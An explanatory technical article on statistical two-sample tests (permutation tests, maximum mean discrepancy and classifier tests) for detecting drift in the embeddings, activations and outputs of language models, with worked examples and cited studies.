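# Two-Sample Tests for Detecting Drift in the Embeddings and Activations of AI Models

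## What drift means and what a two-sample test asks

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same probability distribution. People who run machine learning systems use such tests to detect drift, which is a change over time in the data a system receives or in what the system does with it. With a large language model, the worry is often that the model itself has changed. A company can retrain a model and keep serving it under the same name, and customers, who see only its answers, have no direct way to know. The company can also read the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, and may hope to find a change there before it shows in the answers. Whether a test can detect a change that early depends first on which two sets of data the company compares.

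### Layers, activations and embeddings

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The model looks up a starting vector for each token in a table and then updates it layer by layer (*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, 2024). Each layer adds information from other tokens to the vector, along with the result of a further calculation on the vector itself. The model then uses the last token's vector from the final layer to calculate a probability for every possible next token.

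An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a layer computes for a given input. In Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), each of the 32 layers computes 4,096 numbers per token, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens yields about 131 million numbers.

An *embedding* is a vector that represents a whole text or other item. (Researchers also use the word for the starting vectors in the lookup table, which drift tests rarely use.) Usually a separate encoder model computes the embedding, and it stays fixed while the model under test changes. Last year's answers and today's go through the same encoder, so their vectors are directly comparable. Activations come from the model under test itself, so there is no fixed encoder to make them comparable when that model changes.

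A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller and more specific set of examples, and a *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights at one point in training. *Representational drift* is change in how a model internally represents the same inputs over time or between versions. Neuroscientists use the term for a related phenomenon in brains, where neural responses to a fixed stimulus can change over days and weeks, as *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes.

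### The two-sample problem

The old data are a sample $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from a distribution $P$, and the new data are a sample $y_1, \dots, y_m$ from a distribution $Q$. We observe only the samples, not $P$ or $Q$, and the samples will differ somewhat even if $P = Q$. The *null hypothesis* is the claim that the test tries to reject, here that $P = Q$.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, divide the procedure into four steps. First, the tester chooses a significance level $\alpha$, commonly 0.05. Second, the tester summarizes the difference between the samples in one number, the test statistic, which should be small when $P = Q$ and large otherwise. Third, the tester computes the *p-value*, the probability of a statistic at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. Fourth, the tester rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below $\alpha$.

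The *false alarm rate* of such a test is the probability that it rejects a true null hypothesis, and a valid test keeps this at or below $\alpha$. Its *power* is the probability that it detects a real difference, which depends on the kind and size of the difference. A failure to reject is therefore weak evidence of "no change" until one knows how large a change the test was likely to detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports the smallest shift that its set of questions about self-interest would detect 80 percent of the time. With 30 questions in six wordings each, that shift was about 3 percentage points for a model that gave the safe answer about 95 percent of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions.

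### The permutation test

Computing a p-value requires knowing the statistic's distribution when $P = Q$, and a reliable formula for it is rarely available when the data have thousands of dimensions. A *permutation test* estimates this distribution from the data by repeatedly shuffling the labels "old" and "new" and recomputing the statistic.

A concrete case comes from Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They wanted to know whether a model behind an API, the interface through which customers send requests to a hosted model, had changed between two dates. They sent the single letter "x" and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its likeliest next tokens. These numbers wobble between identical requests to an unchanged model, because servers process requests in shifting batches and on different machines. Checking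 for exact equality would therefore raise an alarm every time. Their test runs as follows:

1. Collect $N$ responses at each date (10 in their benchmark experiments).
2. For each token, average its log probability within each group and take the absolute difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences over all tokens is the statistic $S$.
3. Pool the $2N$ responses, forget their dates, split them at random into two groups of $N$, and compute $S$ again.
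4. Repeat the random split $B$ times.
5. Take as the p-value the share of random splits whose $S$ is at least as large as the real one.

One refinement is standard. The real split is itself one of the possible splits, so one should count it, which gives

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : S_b \ge S\}}{1 + B}.$$

If none of 999 random splits gives a statistic as large as the real split does, $p$ is 0.001 rather than zero. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) proves that a p-value computed this way keeps the false alarm rate at or below $\alpha$.

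Suppose a test compares old scores of 1, 2 and 4 with new scores of 5, 7 and 8. There are 20 ways to assign three "old" and three "new" labels to these scores. If the test uses the absolute difference in means, only the real assignment and the one that swaps the two labels give a difference this large, so $p = 2/20 = 0.10$. This is the lowest possible p-value with three scores on each side. With four on each side, there are 70 assignments and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.03.

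Permutation tests require exchangeability, meaning that under the null hypothesis, rearranging the pooled data must leave their joint probability distribution unchanged. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, call this the essential assumption of permutation methods. If $P = Q$ and the observations are independent, the labels carry no information about the data points, and all $\binom{n+m}{n}$ ways to assign them are equally likely. The rank of the real statistic among all the shuffled ones is then uniform, apart from ties, so it has at most a 5 percent chance of landing in the top 5 percent (*The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, 2026).

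That argument holds for any number of dimensions and any form of statistic. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) requires only that the analyst fix the statistic before looking at the data. A poor choice reduces the test's power but doesn't change the false alarm rate, so the same shuffling works for a difference in averages, a classifier's accuracy, or maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel-based distance between distributions.

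### When observations depend on each other

Data from language models easily violate exchangeability because each token's activation depends on the tokens before it. Nearly all 1,000 activations from a conversation about tax law, for example, reflect that topic. Suppose an analyst takes 50 conversations from March and 50 from October, each 1,000 tokens long, and shuffles the 100,000 activations individually. Each shuffled group then contains about half of every conversation, so the two groups are almost identical. The real groups differ more, even without drift, because they contain different conversations whose topics vary by chance. The statistic for the real groups therefore exceeds the statistic for nearly every shuffle, and the test rejects the hypothesis of no drift.

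Dependence between observations can make a permutation test reject far too often. Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, ran such a test at the 5 percent level on pairs of samples whose distributions were identical. With independent observations, it rejected the null hypothesis 4 percent of the time. When one sample came from a chain in which each value depends on the previous one, it rejected 53 percent of the time, and with two such chains, 68 percent. On synthetic sounds with strong dependence, it rejected 97 percent of the time, and tripling the sample size raised this to 99.5 percent, so more data of the same kind did not fix the problem.

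The remedy is to shuffle independent units. All tokens of a conversation change groups together, and so do all paraphrases of a question. Winkler and colleagues call this whole-block exchangeability. The simplest way to do it is to average each conversation's activations into one vector and test those vectors, which reduces the sample size in the example from 100,000 to 100. According to *Multi-level block permutation*, shuffling in blocks controls false alarms even under strong dependence, but the test loses some power because there are fewer ways to shuffle.

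The same correction applies to tests that don't use permutation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, computed standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, to about what a ninth as many independent questions would give. On MGSM, which puts the same mathematics problems in many languages, the correction nearly doubled it. Kaplan counts the six wordings of a question as one unit and resamples whole questions. Kaplan also compared two samples of answers from the same unchanged model, a check that any drift study could copy. The 95 percent intervals for self-interest excluded zero in 2 of 40 such comparisons, the number expected by chance.

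### Three comparisons under one name

The literature uses "drift detection" for tests on quite different pairs of samples.

Some studies hold one model fixed and compare old inputs with new ones to detect *input drift*, a change in what users send. The test may represent the inputs as activations. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a monitoring system for models that choose between options, averages the model's last-layer activations over the input text and measures their distance from a reference pool. It sets its alarm levels so that at most 5 percent of streams without a shift trigger an alarm. Because the model's weights are fixed, an alarm indicates a change in the inputs. Input drift is common in practice. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, sorted real prompts to OpenAI models by date, user group and place. On a scale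 where values near 0 mean high shift, prompts from different periods scored 0.54 on average and prompts from different places scored 0.05.

Other studies compare two versions of a model by their outputs, as Chauvin and colleagues do with log probabilities. The null hypothesis in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) is that the parameters are the same, $\theta_0 = \theta_1$, whereas Chauvin and colleagues test whether the responses have the same distribution. A change of weights that affects no response makes the hypothesis about parameters false but leaves the one about responses true, and no test on outputs can detect it.

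The remaining way to compare two versions of a model is by their own activations. Kaplan, for instance, ran 115 fixed prompts through each fine-tuned model, read one intermediate layer, and measured how far the activations had moved along directions associated with particular traits. This requires access to the model's internals and some reason to think that the two versions' activations are comparable, since models that behave identically can have different activations.

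These comparisons run together as soon as someone tests activations from live traffic. Suppose that in March 20 percent of a model's conversations are about programming, and that some internal score averages 2.0 on those and 0.5 on everything else. The overall average is $0.2 \times 2.0 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. In autumn a university gives its students access and the programming share rises to 60 percent. The average is now 1.4. With enough conversations any reasonable two-sample test will reject, correctly, because the distributions do differ. But nobody has touched the model. In general the distribution of an activation $h$ over the traffic is

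$$P(h) = \sum_x p(x)\, P(h \mid x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the share of prompt $x$ in the traffic and $P(h \mid x)$ is what the model computes when it gets that prompt. A test on $P(h)$ alone cannot tell which factor moved.

A fixed prompt set removes the ambiguity. If the operator saves 500 prompts in March and runs the same 500 through the model in October, $p(x)$ is the same by construction, so a systematic difference has to come from the model or the system that serves it. Chauvin and colleagues don't try to separate these two causes, and new inference software or different hardware can also trigger their test. A fixed set will miss a change that appears only on prompts outside the set.

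Sometimes an operator has only the logs of live traffic. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) developed a test for that situation in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*. The operator names a context variable $C$ that may change freely, such as the hour or the topic. The null hypothesis is that, for every context that occurs in the new data, the monitored quantity has the same distribution in old and new data. Shuffling the labels freely would destroy the permitted difference in contexts, so the method estimates, for each context, the probability that an item belongs to the new data, and reassigns labels with that probability. In the example above, with equally many conversations from each period, a programming conversation would get the label "October" with probability 3/4, and any other conversation with probability 1/3. The test statistic gives weight mainly to comparisons between items with similar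 contexts.

In Cobb and Van Looveren's simulations, even a slight narrowing of the context made ordinary two-sample tests "wildly uncalibrated", while the context-aware test kept its intended false alarm rate. It was also more powerful than the ordinary test when only one or two of six image categories had changed. These experiments used photographs and simulated numbers, so they support the principle but provide little evidence of how well the method would work on language model activations. The method cannot judge contexts that are missing from the old data. If the first conversations in Korean arrive in October, there is nothing to compare them with. And if the operator picks a context variable that the model influences, such as the length of users' follow-up questions, the test may treat the change it was supposed to find as a change in context.

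### Paired and unpaired designs

A fixed prompt set has another advantage. In an unpaired design the analyst treats the two samples as separate heaps. In a paired design the analyst subtracts, prompt by prompt, the old model's result from the new one's and studies the differences. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' scores on $n$ shared questions, the variance of the estimated average difference is

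$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_A) + \mathrm{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{n},$$

and an unpaired analysis forgoes the last term. Two versions of a model usually find the same questions hard, so the covariance is positive and pairing helps. Miller works through a case with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5, where pairing cuts the variance by a third. That is worth half as many questions again, for no extra queries.

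Pairing also limits the valid shuffles to those that switch labels within a prompt, because the two models' answers to the same prompt resemble each other. *Don't Change My View* (2025), which audits services for hidden changes to a model's standing instructions, follows this rule. It collects several answers per prompt under each condition, embeds them all with one encoder, and re-splits them separately for each prompt. Shuffling freely across prompts creates groups with unequal sets of prompts, which differ more than the real groups do. This makes the test too conservative, whereas ignoring clusters has the opposite effect.

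Paired and unpaired tests can give different results on the same data. If a new version of a model swaps its answers to two prompts, the overall collection of answers is unchanged, so an unpaired test can't detect that both answers have changed. Something close to this happens with real models. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on 2,000 exam questions, asking each question ten times. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points. More than half the questions were too easy or too hard to show much change, but among the rest, accuracy reliably improved on 34 percent and reliably fell on 28 percent.

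The same weights on the same prompt give the same activation at a given token, up to small numerical noise, so a paired test on activations can detect nearly any fine-tuning. The useful null hypothesis is therefore often one that allows some change, such as a change no larger than harmless fine-tuning causes.

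## Maximum mean discrepancy

The simplest statistic for a permutation test on activations is the distance between the average old vector and the average new one, but it misses any change that leaves the average the same. For example, if fine-tuning pushes half of a model's activations up along some axis and the other half down by the same amount, the mean doesn't change. The mean of the squares rises, so a test on squares would detect this change, but it would miss others. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the old and new averages of every function in a very large family and takes the largest difference. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard account, and drift detectors such as Cobb and Van Looveren's build on MMD.

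### From many averages to one number

If every bounded continuous function has the same average under $P$ as under $Q$, then $P = Q$. This fact can't be applied directly to finite samples, because when two samples share no points, some bounded continuous function equals 1 at every old point and 0 at every new one. The largest difference in averages is then at least 1, even if the distribution has not changed. MMD therefore uses a smaller family of functions, defined by a kernel.

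A kernel $k(x, y)$ scores how similar two points are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for points several *bandwidths* $\sigma$ apart. With one point $z$ held fixed, $k(z, \cdot)$ is a smooth bump centered on $z$. Adding up such bumps with positive and negative weights gives functions $f(t) = \sum_i a_i k(z_i, t)$, whose size is

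$$\|f\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} a_i a_j k(z_i, z_j).$$

These functions and their limits form the kernel's *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, $\mathcal{H}$. A function that drops from 1 to 0 between two neighboring points needs large weights of opposite sign, so its norm $\|f\|$ is large. Capping the norm at 1 therefore removes the functions that merely memorize the samples. MMD is the largest difference in means among the functions that remain:

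$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{\|f\| \le 1} \big( \mathbb{E}[f(X)] - \mathbb{E}[f(Y)] \big), \qquad X \sim P,\ Y \sim Q.$$

Nobody has to search for the best $f$. Define the *kernel mean embedding* of $P$ as the function $\mu_P(t) = \mathbb{E}[k(X,t)]$, the average of the bumps centered on points from $P$. (This "embedding" represents a whole distribution, unlike the encoder's vector for a single text.) The average of $f$ under $P$ is the inner product of $f$ with $\mu_P$, so the difference in averages is the inner product of $f$ with $\mu_P - \mu_Q$. Among functions of length 1, that is largest when $f$ points in the direction of $\mu_P - \mu_Q$, and it then equals the length of $\mu_P - \mu_Q$. Hence

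$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \|\mu_P - \mu_Q\|,$$

and multiplying out the square gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)],$$

where $X'$ and $Y'$ are independent copies of $X$ and $Y$. In words, MMD squared is the average similarity among old points plus the average similarity among new points, minus twice the average similarity between old and new. Since only the kernel enters, the data need not be vectors, and kernels for text strings exist too.

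### Characteristic kernels

Some kernels give an MMD of zero for distributions that differ. With $k(x,y) = x \cdot y$, MMD is the distance between the two means. A polynomial kernel of degree two also detects differences in variance, but it cannot distinguish a heavy-tailed distribution from a light-tailed one with the same mean and variance.

A kernel is *characteristic* if different distributions always have different mean embeddings. For such a kernel, MMD is zero only if $P = Q$. Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic for vectors of any dimension, at any bandwidth. Laplace kernels use the distance between two vectors, while Gaussian kernels use the squared distance.

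This guarantee is about distributions and does not ensure that the test will detect a difference at a given sample size. Gretton and colleagues show why with a construction in which no two-sample test can reliably distinguish two different distributions. Suppose $Q$ picks uniformly among 10,000 points drawn from a continuous $P$. The two distributions are very different, since $Q$ can produce only 10,000 values. But 100 draws from $Q$ contain no repeats about 61 percent of the time, and then they have the same distribution as 100 draws from $P$.

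### Two estimators

The natural estimate replaces each expectation with an average over pairs of points:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_u = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j).$$

This estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over repeated samples is the true squared MMD. When $P = Q$, the true value is zero, so the estimate will sometimes be negative, which doesn't indicate a bug.

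The biased estimator keeps the pairs $i = j$ and divides by $n^2$ and $m^2$. It is the exact squared MMD between the two samples, so it is never negative. For a Gaussian kernel each point has similarity 1 with itself, which pushes the estimate up. If $P = Q$ and two independent points have average similarity $\kappa$, its expected value is

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)(1-\kappa).$$

With 100 points on each side and $\kappa = 0.5$, this is 0.01, and it shrinks as the samples grow.

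In a permutation test, the choice between the biased and unbiased estimators often makes no difference. The total similarity among the pooled points is the same however they are split. With equal sample sizes and a Gaussian kernel, both estimators therefore increase with the total similarity within groups, so they rank the shuffles identically. The bias does harm when someone reports a raw MMD value without a test, because the biased estimator gives a positive distance between two small samples from the same model.

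### A worked example

Take $X = \{0, 1\}$ and $Y = \{2, 3\}$ with $\sigma = 1$, so that $k(x,y) = \exp(-(x-y)^2/2)$. The kernel is 0.607 at distance 1, 0.135 at distance 2 and 0.011 at distance 3. Each sample contains a single pair, at distance 1, so both within-sample averages are 0.607. The four cross pairs have similarities 0.135, 0.011, 0.607 and 0.135, with an average of 0.222. So

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_u = 0.607 + 0.607 - 2 \times 0.222 \approx 0.77.$$

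Four points split into two pairs in three ways:

| Split | Unbiased MMD² | Biased MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} (the real one) | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | −0.64 | 0.22 |

The real split gives the largest value under both estimators, and the p-value is 1/3. Four points cannot give a lower p-value, so a test on them cannot reach the 5 percent level.

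The function that attains the largest difference in means is also useful by itself. Gretton and colleagues call it the *witness function*. Up to scale, it is

$$f^*(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i k(x_i,t) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_j k(y_j,t),$$

which is positive where old points are denser and negative where new points are. In the example it equals 0.73 at 0, 0.43 at 1, −0.43 at 2 and −0.73 at 3, and it crosses zero at 1.5. Its average over $X$ minus its average over $Y$ is 1.16, the biased squared MMD again.

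Gretton and colleagues plot the witness function for a normal and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. The function is negative at the center and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between. After rejecting the hypothesis of no drift, an analyst can sort the saved texts by their witness values and read those at both ends to see where the samples differ. Some of the apparent differences will be noise because the function is fitted to the same samples, so it is safer to compute it on one half of the data and read texts from the other.

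### What the bandwidth decides

With a Gaussian kernel, we still have to choose the bandwidth $\sigma$. Whatever the data, the unbiased estimate goes to zero both as $\sigma$ shrinks toward zero and as $\sigma$ grows. This happens because a very narrow kernel makes each point similar only to itself, while a very wide one makes all points equally similar. When $\sigma$ is large but finite, the squared MMD is approximately the squared distance between the two means divided by $\sigma^2$, so using a very wide kernel amounts to comparing means, the approach MMD was meant to improve on.

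The usual default is the *median heuristic*, which sets the bandwidth to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. Shuffling labels doesn't alter the pooled sample, so the permutation test remains valid. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, define the bandwidth as $\sqrt{H/2}$, where $H$ is the median of the squared distances, but note that some authors use $\sqrt{H}$.

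The difference can matter. Suppose the old scores are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and the new ones are −3, −2, 2 and 3. Both have a mean of zero, but the new scores are far more spread out. Going through all 70 ways to assign the labels gives these p-values:

| Bandwidth | p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 1.56 (median heuristic, $\sqrt{H/2}$) | 0.03 |
| 2.20 (median heuristic, $\sqrt{H}$) | 0.09 |
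| 10 | about 0.7 |

On the same eight numbers, one version of the heuristic detects the change at the 5 percent level and the other misses it. At a bandwidth of 2.20, separating the positive scores from the negative ones gives a larger MMD than the real split does. At a bandwidth of 10, the MMD depends only on the means, which are equal.

The eight-number example was chosen to illustrate the point and is weak evidence about typical data, but simulations agree with it. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) compares two-dimensional normal distributions whose centers are 0.2 apart, using 150 points per sample. The MMD test detected the difference in 79 percent of runs with a tenth of the median bandwidth, 90 percent with 0.3 times the median, 33 percent with the median itself, and 4 percent with twice the median. The test's threshold came from a pair of wider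 distributions, also 0.2 apart, that represented a tolerable difference, so the null hypothesis was not $P = Q$. The wide kernel probably did badly because it responds mainly to the distance between centers, which was the same in both pairs.

Garreau and colleagues worked out when the heuristic should be expected to fail. For a shift in the mean of a one-dimensional normal distribution, it picks nearly the bandwidth that maximizes power, at least when the shift is large. For a change in variance it picks one that is too wide. They suspect the same for many problems in which the two distributions are not well separated, which is the situation of anyone looking for early drift. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, found an error in the other direction. The heuristic was the best of the bandwidths they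 tried for shifted normal data with a Gaussian kernel, but for shifted Laplace data with a Laplace kernel, much wider ones had more power. (In both cases power fell as the dimension rose, at every bandwidth.)

The median distance can be a poor bandwidth because it reflects the overall spread of the data. According to *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015), the squared bandwidth is about twice the variance summed over all coordinates. If a model's activations form one cluster per topic, most pairs of points come from different topics, and the median is roughly the distance between clusters. A change in the shape of each cluster happens on a much smaller scale.

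Like any poor choice of statistic, a bad bandwidth reduces power but doesn't raise the false alarm rate. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) reports results for six bandwidths in a related test that allows for a change in context. Power dropped at the smallest and largest, 0.1 and 10, but the false alarm rate stayed near 5 percent at all six. The median heuristic did about as well in these experiments as the best fixed value, so it is a reasonable default.

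### Learning the kernel

One alternative is to choose the kernel that makes the test most powerful for the data at hand. In large samples, the power of an MMD test depends mostly on the ratio

$$J = \frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma_1},$$

where $\sigma_1$ measures how much the estimate varies between samples when $P \ne Q$. Maximizing MMD alone would not work, because multiplying the kernel by 100 raises MMD without changing the test.

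Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, maximize an estimate of $J$ over kernels that contain a neural network $\phi$:

$$k(x,y) = \big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\kappa(\phi(x),\phi(y)) + \varepsilon\big]\, q(x,y).$$

Here $\kappa$ is a Gaussian kernel on the network's outputs and $q$ is a Gaussian kernel on the raw data. The small constant $\varepsilon$ ensures that the whole kernel is characteristic even if the network maps different inputs to the same output. A plain Gaussian kernel treats a given distance the same way everywhere, whereas this one can be more sensitive to distance in some regions than in others.

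If the kernel is trained on the same points used for the test, the permutation test is valid only if the network is retrained after every shuffle, because a flexible network can find a difference between any two finite samples. Liu and colleagues therefore split the data, train the kernel on one part, and run the permutation test on the rest.

The test with the learned kernel detected differences more often than one with a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth was also optimized for power. On 400 real handwritten digits against 400 from an image generator, the learned kernel detected the difference 99.6 percent of the time and the Gaussian kernel 36 percent. Even with 1,000 images on each side, the Gaussian kernel reached only 89 percent. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, two photograph collections that were meant to match, the rates were 74 percent for the learned kernel and 32 percent for the Gaussian.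 The training objective also mattered, since the same kind of kernel trained as a classifier instead of for power detected the difference between real and generated digits 80 percent of the time.

The advantage nearly disappeared on four-dimensional particle physics data, where the rates at 3,000 points were 40 and 38 percent. So the gain depends on whether the data have structure that a single bandwidth handles poorly. Activations probably have such structure, but these experiments did not use them. Splitting the data is also a problem for small studies, since an operator who trains on half of 500 saved prompts has only 250 left for testing.

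Kernels are harder to train when a sample mixes several sources. In *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) trained MMD kernels to separate human from machine text. When the machine text came from several language models, the variance of the MMD estimate rose sharply and the test's power became unstable. Training favors kernels that make the texts within each sample look alike, which is hard when they come from different models. They therefore left similarity among machine texts out of the training objective and restored it for the test. Live chatbot traffic is also a mixture, so the same problem could arise there.

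### Combining several bandwidths

Another way to avoid a bad bandwidth is to try many. Running ten tests and keeping the lowest p-value would raise too many false alarms, up to 40 percent if the tests were independent. In *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test*, Schrab, Kim and colleagues (2023) run a test at each bandwidth and reject if any of them passes a stricter threshold, set to keep the combined false alarm rate at the chosen level. They prove that this control holds at any sample size. The method needs no held-out data, and on images its power came close to that of tests that use neural networks. The software described in *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (2026) uses ten bandwidths.

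The test statistic can also be the largest MMD over all bandwidths, after dividing each MMD by its standard deviation. *Gaussian Approximation for High-Dimensional Weighted and Two-Sample U-statistics with Size-Dependent Kernels* (2025) derives thresholds for maxima of this kind. A permutation test can also set the threshold, provided it recomputes the maximum for every shuffle. *MMD-Fuse* (Biggs, Schrab and Gretton, 2023) replaces the maximum with a smoothed version and chooses the kernels from the pooled data without using the sample labels, which again avoids splitting the data.

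With a few hundred prompts, an aggregated test seems the better starting point. A learned kernel becomes attractive when there is plenty of data and the expected difference is complex.

### Computing cost

The standard estimate uses the similarity between every pair of points in the pooled sample. That is about 500,000 pairs for 500 prompts per version, which a laptop handles easily, and about 200 million for 10,000 prompts per version. The permutation test needs no new similarities, because each shuffle only regroups the existing ones and sums them again.

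Gretton and colleagues also give an estimator whose cost grows in proportion to the sample size. It takes two old and two new points at a time, computes

$$h = k(x_1,x_2) + k(y_1,y_2) - k(x_1,y_2) - k(x_2,y_1),$$

moves on to the next four points, and averages the results. With 10,000 points per side it needs 20,000 similarities. It also needs almost no memory, which suits continuous monitoring, and its average is approximately normal, so a formula can replace the shuffling. In exchange it is much noisier. On the four points of the worked example it gives 0.60 or 0.94, depending on the order of the new points, and the full estimate of 0.77 is the average of the two. The shortcut makes sense when data are cheap and computation is the limit. A fixed prompt set is usually the opposite case.

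*A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) approximates the similarities using a small set of reference points but still sets the test's threshold by permutation.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers change the statistic. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) rearranges the sum over pairs so that the statistic follows a standard normal distribution in large samples without drift. The test therefore needs no shuffling, and it still uses most of the information in the pairs. *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025) splits MMD into components and keeps only those that the sample estimates well, because the rest add mostly noise.

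MMD with a fixed kernel also has a theoretical weakness. A test is *minimax optimal* if no other test can reliably detect smaller differences in the worst case. *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reviews results showing that fixed-kernel MMD is not minimax optimal for natural ways of measuring the difference between $P$ and $Q$. Regularization restores optimality by giving more weight to components of the difference that barely affect ordinary MMD, and convolution does so by using a kernel that narrows as the sample grows. A bandwidth that worked for 200 prompts may therefore be too wide for 20,000.

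In *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026), the null hypothesis is that the distributions differ by more than a set margin, so rejecting it is evidence that they are close. In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) replace MMD with other measures of difference. They focus on the hockey-stick divergence, which is zero as long as no event's probability rises by more than a chosen factor. They use it to check whether a model has forgotten data that its developers tried to remove.

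*A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) constructs a test that ignores a chosen family of transformations, such as rotations. With ordinary MMD, rotating one model's activations but not the other's can produce a large value, even if the rotation does not change the model's behavior.

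## Classifier two-sample tests

MMD needs a kernel, which the analyst has to choose or train. Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. If $P = Q$, no classifier can beat chance on fresh data, so accuracy reliably above chance is evidence that the distributions differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab set out the procedure in five steps:

1. Label every old point 0 and every new point 1, and pool them.
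2. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier $f$ on the training set, so that $f(z)$ estimates the probability that $z$ is new.
4. Predict "new" whenever $f(z) > 1/2$, and compute the accuracy $\hat t$ on the held-out set.
5. Compute the p-value of this accuracy, and reject the null hypothesis if it is below $\alpha$.

Classifier two-sample tests on activations need held-out data, because a linear classifier in 4,096 dimensions can perfectly separate 1,000 points under almost any labeling. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2016) points out that training accuracy is then close to 1 for the real labels and for every shuffle of them, so a permutation test on training accuracy has no power.

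With a fixed prompt set, the old and new activations for each prompt should go on the same side of the train/test split. Otherwise, a classifier that has memorized a prompt from its old activation in the training set will label the new, held-out activation "old", and accuracy can fall below chance. As in any paired test, only label swaps within a prompt are valid.

### The null distribution and the power

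Suppose that $P = Q$, that the held-out points are independent, and that each is equally likely to be old or new. The classifier depends only on the training set. Whatever it predicts for a held-out point, the label matches with probability 1/2, because the point carries no information about its label. The number of correct predictions among $n_{te}$ held-out points is therefore binomial:

$$n_{te}\,\hat t \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(n_{te}, \tfrac12).$$

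Under the null hypothesis, accuracy is approximately normal for large $n_{te}$, with mean 1/2 and standard deviation $1/(2\sqrt{n_{te}})$, even if the classifier is poor. At the 5 percent level, the test rejects when accuracy exceeds $1/2 + 1.645/(2\sqrt{n_{te}})$. With 400 held-out points, this threshold is 54.1 percent, so the test rejects if at least 217 predictions are correct.

Comparing a classifier's accuracy with 1/2 requires balanced classes. If 80 percent of the data are old, a classifier that always answers "old" is right 80 percent of the time. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by averaging the error rates of the two classes. The expected average is 1/2 under the null hypothesis, whatever the class proportions.

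Now suppose the distributions differ and the classifier's true accuracy is $1/2 + \epsilon$. The measured accuracy is then approximately normal with mean $1/2 + \epsilon$ and variance $(1/4 - \epsilon^2)/n_{te}$. The probability that it exceeds the threshold gives Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula:

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n_{te}} - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)/2}{\sqrt{1/4 - \epsilon^2}}\right),$$

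where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Take a classifier that is right 55 percent of the time, so $\epsilon = 0.05$. With 400 held-out points the numerator is $1 - 0.822 = 0.178$ and the denominator is 0.497, which gives a power of about 0.64. With 1,000 points the power is about 0.94, and with 100 it is only 0.26. A classifier that is right 51 percent of the time needs about 15,500 held-out points for a power of 0.8.

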